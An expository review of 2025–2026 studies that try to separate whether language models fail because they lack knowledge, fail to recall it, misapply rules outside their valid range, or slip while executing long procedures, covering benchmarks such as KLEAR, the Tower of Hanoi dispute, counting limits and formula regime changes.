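Hard questions usually need rarer knowledge as well as more skill in applying it, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, tried to hold the knowledge fixed. They started with 7,340 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams and similar sources, and had GPT-5.4 grade each one by how much application it demands:

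- **A0:** The fact or rule is itself the answer.
- **A1:** The question states outright how the rule fits the case.
- **A2:** One rule applies, but the solver must judge whether the case meets its condition.
- **A3:** Two or more rules compete, and the solver must decide which one governs the case.

About 61% of the questions were A0, so a model could get a good score on these exams with very little application.

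Kim and colleagues then picked A1 and A2 questions as seeds. For each seed, GPT-5.5 wrote a closed list of the rules, definitions and facts behind the question, how they relate to each other, and what lies outside the list. It then wrote new questions at a higher level using only that list. With the list, 1.9% of the new questions needed outside facts, compared with 20.4% when the researchers merely told the generator to stick to the seed's knowledge. Of 1,964 candidates, 287 passed automated checks and human review.

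One seed describes fire investigators hanging charcoal in the space above debris to recover traces of petrol, and asks for the name of the method, which is adsorption. The A2 version replaces "charcoal" with small black carbon granules, so the solver has to recognise what they do. The A3 version keeps the activated carbon, and the answer is still adsorption, but it adds distractions. A hot water bath and droplets under the lid suggest steam distillation, a vial of solvent suggests solvent extraction, and the empty space above the debris suggests the headspace method.

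Eight models answered the 287 questions in late 2026 under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, they saw only the question and its options. In the knowledge condition, they also got three facts from the list. In the last condition, they got those facts plus statements about how to apply them. GPT-5.4 wrote the facts and statements without seeing the questions, and all questions from the same seed came with the same ones.

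| Models | Level | Closed book | With facts | With facts and application statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Korean models | A2 | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| | A3 | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 | A2 | 70.5% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| | A3 | 64.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | A2 | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| | A3 | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

At A2, the facts alone removed about three quarters of the errors for the Korean and open models and nearly all of them for the two proprietary ones. At A3 they removed between 37% and 49%. So when rules compete, knowing the rules is often not enough. (The eighth model, Aya Expanse 32B, scored much lower throughout and often gave no readable answer.)

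Kim and colleagues conclude that many of the remaining A3 errors lie in applying knowledge rather than lacking it, since the application statements fix a good share of them. The fire question makes this less clear. With no help, the Korean model A.X K1 chose the headspace method. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which is also wrong. It chose adsorption only when told that the recovery principle, not the location, decides the method, and that capture on an adsorbent counts as adsorption even if a solvent comes later. That is a convention of fire forensics, and a person could know all four definitions without having learned it, so in this case the "application" statement looks a lot like another missing fact.

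### What the failure labels add

The study also used GPT-5.4 to read the traces behind wrong closed-book answers and label each error as a failure of knowledge or of application. On the 30 seeds with questions at all three levels, application failures made up 37.3% of the three Korean models' errors at A1, 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3. The share of knowledge failures fell from 41.8% at A1 to 14.3% at A3.

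These percentages are shares of errors, and they fit 67 wrong answers out of 90 at A1 and 91 out of 129 at A3. On those counts, application failures did become more common, rising from 25 in 90 answers (28%) to 70 in 129 (54%). But knowledge failures fell from 28 in 90 (31%) to 13 in 129 (10%), which is odd because the design keeps the required knowledge the same. A model that lacks the definition of adsorption at A1 should still lack it at A3. Perhaps the longer A3 questions help the model recall what it needs, or perhaps a long case with competing rules makes a grader more likely to call any mistake a misapplied rule.

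An earlier stage of Kim and colleagues' study also provides direct evidence that the labels are imprecise. They gave two of the Korean models the required knowledge on 702 questions with knowledge or application failures. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors labelled as wrong recall, and 75.9% and 78.9% of those labelled as stating the right rule but misjudging its scope. If the second label were accurate, restating the rule should have helped far less. A second try would probably have corrected some of the errors anyway, and the models may attend more to a rule in the prompt than to one they recall in passing. Even so, a label based on reading a trace is a poor guide to whether supplying knowledge will help.

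The drop in accuracy between A2 and A3 is also uncertain. On the 30 matched seeds, A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 93.3% to 81.7%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels. More seeds favoured A2 than A3 for every model, but the difference was statistically significant only for A.X K1 (p = 0.019), and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight models. Most likely, the effect is real for most models and 30 seeds are too few to measure it well.

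The selection of questions also makes the scores harder to interpret. Nearly all the seeds were questions that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong, so those models' low scores partly reflect how the seeds were chosen. The researchers also threw out any new question that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, could answer. This filter removed a larger share of the A2 questions than of the A3 questions, which should have made the remaining A2 questions unusually hard and narrowed the gap between A2 and A3 scores. Kim and colleagues point out that models from GPT-6.1 Sol's developer wrote and checked the questions, which may have favoured GPT-6.1 Sol. Even so, its flat score is a reason not to treat the A3 drop as a fixed feature of language models.

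Almost all of this concerns condition faults. Of the 5,808 wrong answers on the original exams, the classifier attributed only two to calculation errors. A benchmark like this can show whether a model picks the right rule, but not whether it would carry out a long procedure correctly.

### Knowledge that the model had but didn't recall

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, address more directly whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to recall it. They had a model reason through a science question, extracted individual facts ("knowledge ingredients") from its trace, and gave them to another model facing the same question. In much of the work, they compare ordinary models from 2024 (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) with versions of the same models that they trained further on written reasoning.

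When given the relevant facts in the prompt, an ordinary model could beat its reasoning-trained counterpart that lacked them by 10% or more. So a large part of what reasoning training adds on these questions seems to be producing the right facts. When both kinds of model received the same facts from a strong reasoner, the reasoning-trained ones still did better, which suggests that they also use facts better.

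The most useful result for diagnosis is that giving the ordinary model facts from the reasoning-trained version's trace could improve its score even when it already had that knowledge. It had failed to recall the facts, so an evaluator who looked only at the improvement would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was missing.

One obvious objection is that the ingredients also hint at which facts are relevant. A trace about a chemistry problem mentions only the facts that matter for that problem, so a model given the molar mass of aluminium, and nothing about other metals, also gets a strong hint about which metal to consider. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this by writing one set of facts for all questions from a seed without looking at the questions.

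Another approach is to give the model more time to think but no new information. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort on a collection of science benchmarks, and kept the 1,260 questions that at least one of them got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Unless it made a lucky guess, a model that succeeds this way must already have had the knowledge. On a sample of these questions, human reviewers attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

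Questions can easily pass the filter by luck. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at either setting, and gets one try at each, the question will pass a quarter of the time. But GPT-5, which wasn't used to choose the questions, also showed a wider gap between its high and low settings on them, 12.2 points compared with 3.0 on the full collection. That would be hard to explain if the filter had mostly selected questions by luck.

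For a single question, the easiest check is to ask the model for the fact on its own. If it can define adsorption when asked, but gets the fire question right only when the definition is in the prompt, then it originally failed to recall the definition.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

An evaluator can also supply the entire procedure instead of a few facts. The best-known attempt, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), led to a public argument in June 2025. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number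 of moves.

The models did well on small stacks, but beyond a certain size they solved almost none. As the stacks approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Performance didn't improve, and accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces.

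"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that giving reasoning models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not improve their performance. The paper calls this surprising, because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one, and treats it as evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. A simpler explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most famous exercises in computer science, so the models almost certainly knew the algorithm already and gained nothing from being told it. The result is good evidence that the models weren't missing the method, but it does very little to explain why they failed to execute it.

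Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objecting among other things that the models ran out of tokens or expected to. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full list of moves for roughly 12 disks. But most of the models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the limit.

The first version of the reply had a stronger case, but it depended on models having to write out the complete list of moves again at every step. That would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. Lawsen corrected the estimate after commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised version, Lawsen argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes a model's output saying it was cutting the list short to avoid making it too long. This probably explains some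 failures, but not the wrong moves near the start of a list that Shojaee and colleagues also found. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50.

Lawsen also asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", though the reply gives no figures and is based on few trials. A model could produce this program from memory, since it appears in many textbooks. But the program is still a correct general procedure, which confirms that the models weren't failing for lack of one.

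The most embarrassing objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or, for a smaller boat that holds k, there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs. Shojaee's team had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had given the models zero for not solving it.

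This was a bad mistake, but it doesn't explain all of the models' failures, because they had already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an illegal move after about four. The same model could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seldom seen larger River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

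River Crossing is the puzzle where the models might have lacked a method, so supplying a procedure would have been most informative there. But the published comparison covers only the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

### How small error rates add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that the dispute confuses planning with execution. The models had the plan for the Tower of Hanoi and followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Any system that makes occasional mistakes will eventually make one if the task is long enough.

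The arithmetic is simple. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

With a step accuracy of 99% and a target of 50%, this gives 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it gives 693 steps, and at 99.99% about 6,930. Single-step test scores would make it seem that progress had nearly stopped, even though the model could now handle tasks 100 times as long.

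The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself and that every step is equally risky. The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit the second assumption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Even if "nearly perfect" means only 95% accuracy, a constant slip rate would give about 66% at eight disks. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions in its traces were correct. Either its slips became more common as the puzzle grew, or it wasn't carefully executing the algorithm.

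To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no recall from training. The prompt supplies the knowledge as a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Each turn supplies the plan as a list of one or more of those words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

Almost all the models tested got the first step right nearly every time. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so the model's step accuracy must have fallen during the run.

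Part of the reason is that earlier errors lead to new ones. Sinha's team edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured how often it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They scored only the update, so an inherited wrong total didn't count against the model. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Very large models were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. The team calls this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the same pattern, so a conversation full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

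Letting the model think before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the non-thinking models. An evaluator can therefore test a model that has started making errors by removing its mistakes from the conversation. If the model recovers, it still had the method.

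Thinking also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in a single turn. With it, and with a target of 80% accuracy, the 2025 scores were:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
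| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The last column comes from the formula above, so it assumes a constant rate of slips. All four models would look flawless on a ten-step test. Sinha and colleagues warn that a sum is an easy case, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. The Tower of Hanoi doesn't allow this, since every move depends on the one before.

### Counting, where the limit is sudden

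Counting a row of identical items needs no special knowledge, and every model can state the procedure. Dai and Fan's test measures how far a model can count before most of its answers are no longer exact. In November 2026 results for 205 models, the median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest limit was 627.

These failures don't look like accumulated slips. If the model were equally likely to slip on every item, a row would have to be about seven times longer for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20% (ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2). In a typical model, accuracy stayed near 100% on shorter rows, fell from above 80% to below 20% as the row grew by only a tenth of the limit, and was soon close to zero.

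Many of the wrong answers were round numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, so it had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens. They offer a plausible reason for the sharp contrast with the running sum. Written reasoning helps when a model can note an intermediate result and find its place again, but a row of identical letters has nothing to mark the place. Copying the row out first doesn't solve this, because the two models they tested on copying also began to make errors after a few hundred items.

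The limit also depends on how the row looks. One frontier model counted up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, although a general counting method would not be affected by the separator.

The May 2026 version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, compared the models' method to counting on fingers and took the results as explicit evidence that all models lack open-ended logical generalisation. The November version more cautiously treats a link between counting and longer work as a hypothesis. That seems right, because three of the models could follow chains of pointers and updates well beyond their counting limits, so long as each intermediate value had a name.

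Whether a model is diagnosed as lacking a method depends on the range the evaluator chose in advance. The typical model has a working method for counting up to 40 items without tools, but no model whose limit has been measured has one that works up to 1,000. Repeating the instructions wouldn't help a model count that high, but a counting tool would.

### Ninety-five easy steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models explicit procedures for calculations. Each procedure starts with two numbers and lists steps such as "add the last two results" or "divide this result by that one", and the model has to return the final value. In tests from May 2026, 15 open models averaged 63% accuracy on 5-step procedures and 20% on 95-step procedures.

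These two numbers can't be used to estimate a slip rate. A model that gets five steps right 63% of the time has a step accuracy of about 91%, and at that rate it would complete 95 steps only 0.015% of the time. The actual 20% is more than a thousand times higher, probably because the average mixes very different models and tasks. An old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got very little right at any length, while others started high and fell by more than 55 points. The study didn't include any commercial frontier models.

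The calculations are also a source of errors. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication made some of the correct answers larger than 10¹⁹⁰, and models had to match them to three decimal places. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so the answer key is probably rounded for some of these problems, and an exact answer would be marked wrong.

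Other results are more informative about how well models follow a procedure. When steps in one set of recipes could use results from further back, up to seven steps earlier, accuracy fell by about 24 points, although the kind of arithmetic stayed the same. A model that uses the wrong earlier result has made a binding fault, and looking further back gives it more wrong results to choose from.

Many models also didn't finish. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest recipes, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the recipe contained. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of responses with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Once a model had given a wrong answer, it almost never gave a right one later.

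Skipped steps are hard to classify. The model has been given the procedure and can do each operation, so it isn't missing the method. But because it never attempted the step, the error isn't quite an execution slip either. Panda and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to maintain the state of the procedure. Some of the models may just have been shortening a tedious task, as Lawsen argued about the Tower of Hanoi.

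### Leaving the arithmetic to a computer

An evaluator can also run the test in reverse, taking the execution away from the model and seeing which errors remain. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) had models write a short program for each school maths problem, which a computer then ran. They then changed the numbers in the problems but kept the solution procedure the same. A model that has the procedure should write essentially the same program each time.

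| Model | Answer format | Original problems | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Written reasoning | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| | Program | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Written reasoning | 97.0% | 73.8% |
| | Program | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written reasoning | 91.9% | 72.5% |
| | Program | 88.9% | 75.7% |

Programs narrowed the gap for all three models, so calculation errors probably caused part of the original drop. Arithmetic slips can't explain the remaining gap of 13 to 20 points, because a computer did the calculations. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that models reproduce solution templates without understanding the problem's structure.

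The size of the remaining gap is doubtful, though. About 8% of the answer keys for the changed problems were wrong, because a program had generated them. Zhou's team say that removing the bad ones makes only a modest difference, which is a little surprising, since that many wrong keys could lower a perfect model's score by 8 points.

Rounding accounts for another large part. When the numbers in a problem change, the minimum number of books may come out at 3.4, which the program has to round up to 4. In a separate run, correcting for this raised Llama's accuracy on the changed problems from 69.2% to 76.0%, closing almost half of its gap. The program had the right formula, numbers and arithmetic, but the model hadn't accounted for the need for a whole number of books.

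## Changing the problem so that the familiar method no longer applies

The clinic patient differs from the patient in the original disease question only in that the 1% disease rate doesn't apply. An evaluator can build cases like this by taking a problem that a familiar method solves, changing one fact so that the method fails, and working out in advance what answer the method would now give. For the clinic patient, the method gives 9.2%, but the right answer is 81%. A model that answers 9.2% has almost certainly used the wrong disease rate, whereas an answer of 40% would point to some other mistake.

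The original and altered questions are matched problems, meaning they differ in only one respect, so a difference in results can be attributed to it. They are the most direct test for condition faults. The original question also shows whether the model can use the familiar method at all. If it can't, its failure on the altered question provides very little information.

Good pairs are hard to write. If the altered problem also takes more skill, the model may fail it for that reason alone.

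### An early attempt in mathematics

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) faced this difficulty in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest problems from a collection of American school competition questions and edited each in two ways. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, left the original solution method valid. The hard edit also changed as little text as possible, but made that method stop working.

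In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This puts the second presenter in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer drops to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three must sit together, but ignored the order and answered 1/12. Over 20 tries it got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

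| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

These models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful lesson in design. Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so the drop in the last column doesn't measure misapplied methods alone. After reading 20 errors, they estimated that 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from reusing the original method or its assumptions. Most of the other mistakes presumably happened because the problems were harder.

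Huang and colleagues also tried showing each model the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some of those changes must be chance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the round-table problem right only half the time anyway. But a worked solution that an evaluator supplies as help can also lead the model to the wrong method.

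### Riddles without the trick

If the altered problem is easier than the original, added difficulty can't explain a drop in accuracy. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to recognize that Monday is three days after Friday.

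A hundred adults found the altered riddles much easier, as one would expect, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the altered riddles, with 50.7% correct compared with 84.9% on the originals, usually because they invented a trick that wasn't there.

To test memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern would be unlikely if the models worked out each answer from the text.

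The result calls for caution, mainly because none of the models had its thinking mode on. "How is that possible?" is also an odd question to ask about a three-day stay and hints at a trick, although the human participants read the same words and mostly weren't fooled.

Thinking doesn't always help, at least in older models. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B falling back on the standard solutions to famous puzzles that had been subtly changed. When the prompt said outright that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, the model assumed this was a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The model guessed wrongly what the user meant, which is a different failure from not noticing the change. An evaluator who alters a famous puzzle should make it obvious that the change is deliberate.

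### A formula inside and outside its range

*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most careful set of matched problems so far. The problems come from atmospheric and environmental science, where many formulas are approximations that hold only within a certain range.

Carbon dioxide is a good example. Adding it to the air changes the Earth's energy balance by an amount called radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre. Starting from a concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), each extra ppm adds about 0.0191 W/m² at first. For a small increase, it is enough to multiply this rate S by the number of ppm added. But each further ppm adds a little less than the one before, and over a large increase the forcing follows a logarithm:

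$$F_{\text{linear}} = S\,(C - C_0) \qquad F_{\text{log}} = S\,C_0 \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. For an increase from 280 to 285 ppm, the linear formula gives 0.0955 W/m² and the logarithmic one 0.0947 W/m², a difference of less than 1%. For a doubling to 560 ppm, they give 5.35 and 3.71 W/m², so the linear result is 44% too high, though nothing about the calculation looks wrong.

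Ran and colleagues collected 72 mechanisms like this from textbooks and research papers, and wrote four versions of a problem for each:

- **Inside:** The familiar formula is valid.
- **Outside:** One quantity has changed, and the familiar formula fails.
- **Formula given:** The outside problem, plus a sentence stating the correct formula.
- **Warning only:** The outside problem, plus a sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold, but not what replaces it.

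They kept a mechanism only if the two formulas agreed to within 2% inside the range and differed by at least 15% outside it. Every version contained all the quantities that the correct formula needs. Models answered by writing a short program, which a computer then ran, so arithmetic slips should account for very few of the errors. A few of the other cases show how far apart the two answers can be:

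| Quantity | What the familiar formula leaves out | Familiar formula | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltwater from a snowpack | Snow below 0 °C has to warm up before it melts | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Falling speed of a very small particle | Air no longer acts as a continuous fluid at that size | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Wind speed on a Doppler radar display | Readings wrap around above a maximum speed | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |

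### How often models used the wrong formula

**Frontier models with thinking on rarely made these mistakes on the study's textbook problems.** Besides the 72 mechanisms, Ran and colleagues used 46 textbook problems that they had altered in a similar way. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 scored 98.6% on these and DeepSeek V4 Flash 97.1%, both higher than their scores on the unaltered originals. With thinking off, they scored 78.3% and 56.5%. The study doesn't report their scores on the 72 mechanisms with thinking on, so the failures below come from open models, most of them fairly small, and from frontier models with thinking off.

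Accuracy on the 72 mechanisms was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the range than inside it across 16 configurations of nine open models, most of which were tested both with and without thinking. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 lost about 12 points, GPT-5.4 about 20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 28.

Depending on the configuration, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers outside the range were within 2% of the value computed in advance from the misused formula. An unrelated mistake would rarely be so close, so in most of these cases the model must have used the familiar formula. The remaining wrong answers could have other causes, such as using a different unsuitable formula or making a mistake with the right one.

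Thinking reduced the gap for some open models but not for others. The gap fell from 28 points to 13 for Gemma 4 31B but grew from 31 to 53 for Qwen3-8B. A wider gap can accompany better answers. On 38 of the textbook problems, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 8.8% to 28.9% on the altered versions and from 27.2% to 54.4% on the originals. The gap on these problems widened because accuracy rose more on the originals, so reporting only the gap would wrongly suggest that thinking made the model worse.

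The evidence from textbook problems is also weaker than the evidence from the 72 mechanisms. As a control, the researchers made other edits that changed a detail but left the method valid. On a set of 54 new problems, edits that broke the method lowered scores by 12.7 points more than the control edits did, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 21.3. The difference was similar on an earlier set of 38, but its interval just included zero. The researchers had also set thresholds in advance for both kinds of problem. Fifteen of the 16 configurations met the threshold for the mechanisms, but only one met both thresholds.

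When a model uses the wrong formula, the error can be large. Ran and colleagues applied the original method to 280 altered textbook problems, and half of the answers were off by more than 55%. They calculated these errors rather than observing them in models' work, and they chose alterations that move the correct answer away from the one the original method gives, so the typical error in real work is probably smaller.

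### Not noticing, or having nothing else to use

A model that uses the linear formula for a doubling of carbon dioxide may not have noticed that the formula no longer applies, or it may have noticed but been unable to come up with the logarithmic one. The warning and the stated formula are meant to distinguish between these explanations.

Warning the models raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, leaving accuracy between 8 points below and 14 points above its level inside the range, depending on the configuration.

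If the models had known the right formula and just failed to notice the change, the warning should have helped far more than it did. So although many of these errors look like condition faults, the models seem to use the familiar formula because they can't come up with another one.

Stating a formula, like supplying a fact, also hints at what is relevant. A smaller experiment separates this hint from the knowledge itself. On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash without thinking got 23% of the outside problems right. It got 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas in the prompt, including the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Having the formula available added 31 points, and having it picked out added another 43. Some of that second gain may come from not having to read a long list, but the model clearly had trouble choosing the formula too.

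The models also had some of the formulas in memory but didn't recall them. When prompted to list relevant formulas before solving, Qwen3.5-9B gained 11.3 points of accuracy outside the range. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula was valid. It said no for 32% of the outside problems and 6% of the inside ones, so it could partly tell the two apart. Strangely, its wrong answers to outside problems matched the misused formula 53% of the time when it had judged the formula invalid, and 52% of the time when it had judged it valid.

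This comparison leaves out the problems that the model got right, which is where a useful judgement would have had its effect. In another experiment, which includes those problems, the models judged the formula before solving, and the researchers then reminded them if they had called it invalid. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point. A model that has just rejected the linear formula but has no better one may well use it anyway.

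Models also tended to fail on the same mechanisms. Every open configuration failed on the same seven, including the square-root law for methane's forcing and the exponential rise of water vapour pressure with temperature. The researchers later reworded three of the seven for their training experiments, so unclear wording may have contributed to the failures.

### What training could repair

Ran and colleagues then looked at which of these failures training can fix. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many problems, gets a reward for each correct answer, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. In this study, the prompt never included the formula, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

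For each mechanism, they drew 64 samples on each of 20 outside problems before training, or 1,280 samples in all, and computed pass@64. This predicted very well which mechanisms training would repair. Given one mechanism that training repaired and one that it didn't, the repaired one had the higher pass@64 about 91% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone repaired only three of the 19 mechanisms that the models had never solved in 1,280 samples, one of 14 for Qwen3-8B and two of five for Qwen3.5-9B.

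Much of this follows from how the training works. The algorithm samples eight answers to a problem and scores each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r + 10^{-6}}$$

Here rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and s_r its standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong, every rᵢ equals the average, every Aᵢ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of p per sample, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

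$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

This chance is 57% if the model succeeds one time in ten, about 4% if it succeeds one time in 200, and zero if it never succeeds. The results for Qwen3-8B follow the same pattern. It learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms where fewer than 0.5% of its original samples were correct, and all 10 where more than 10% were. After another 200 steps of training on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, it still hadn't learned any of them. For seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500 samples earned a reward.

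Worked examples changed this in an experiment on 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely or never solved and that reinforcement learning had failed to fix. The researchers gave the model the correct formula, had it write a working program, and then trained it on that program paired with the problem stated without the formula. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four examples, then applied the same reinforcement learning in every case. They ran the whole experiment twice.

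The model learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of the eight without. Final accuracy was 61 points higher with examples, though the interval is wide (39 to 83) because there were so few mechanisms. The examples mostly helped by giving reinforcement learning a starting point. After training on a single example, accuracy was only 3.3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%.

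Training instead on a one-sentence statement of the formula had no clear effect. The models never reproduced the sentence when asked, so they may not have learned it.

In another experiment, a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B was given the correct formula and provided token-by-token guidance to the model being trained. On seven mechanisms that the model had never solved, accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. When the copy was given a formula for a different mechanism, accuracy stayed at 0%, so the gain depended on the correct formula.

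### Was the method already there?

These results may seem to provide a test for a missing method. The argument is that if rewards alone can teach a model to use a formula, the model must already have had it. A reward only marks an answer right or wrong and can't contain the square-root law for methane, so the model has to come up with the law itself before training can reinforce it.

This is a reasonable argument, but it adds less than it seems to. Most of the mechanisms that training repaired were ones the model had already solved now and then, so sampling had already given some evidence of the method. (Only some, because when the researchers reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, about half of them gave wrong answers. Those had been right by coincidence.)

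A failure to learn is even weaker evidence. If the model never samples a correct answer, it gets no reward and has nothing to learn from, whether it lacks the formula or has it but rarely uses it. The failure therefore adds little to what the 1,280 samples had already shown. Even 1,280 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about one in 430.

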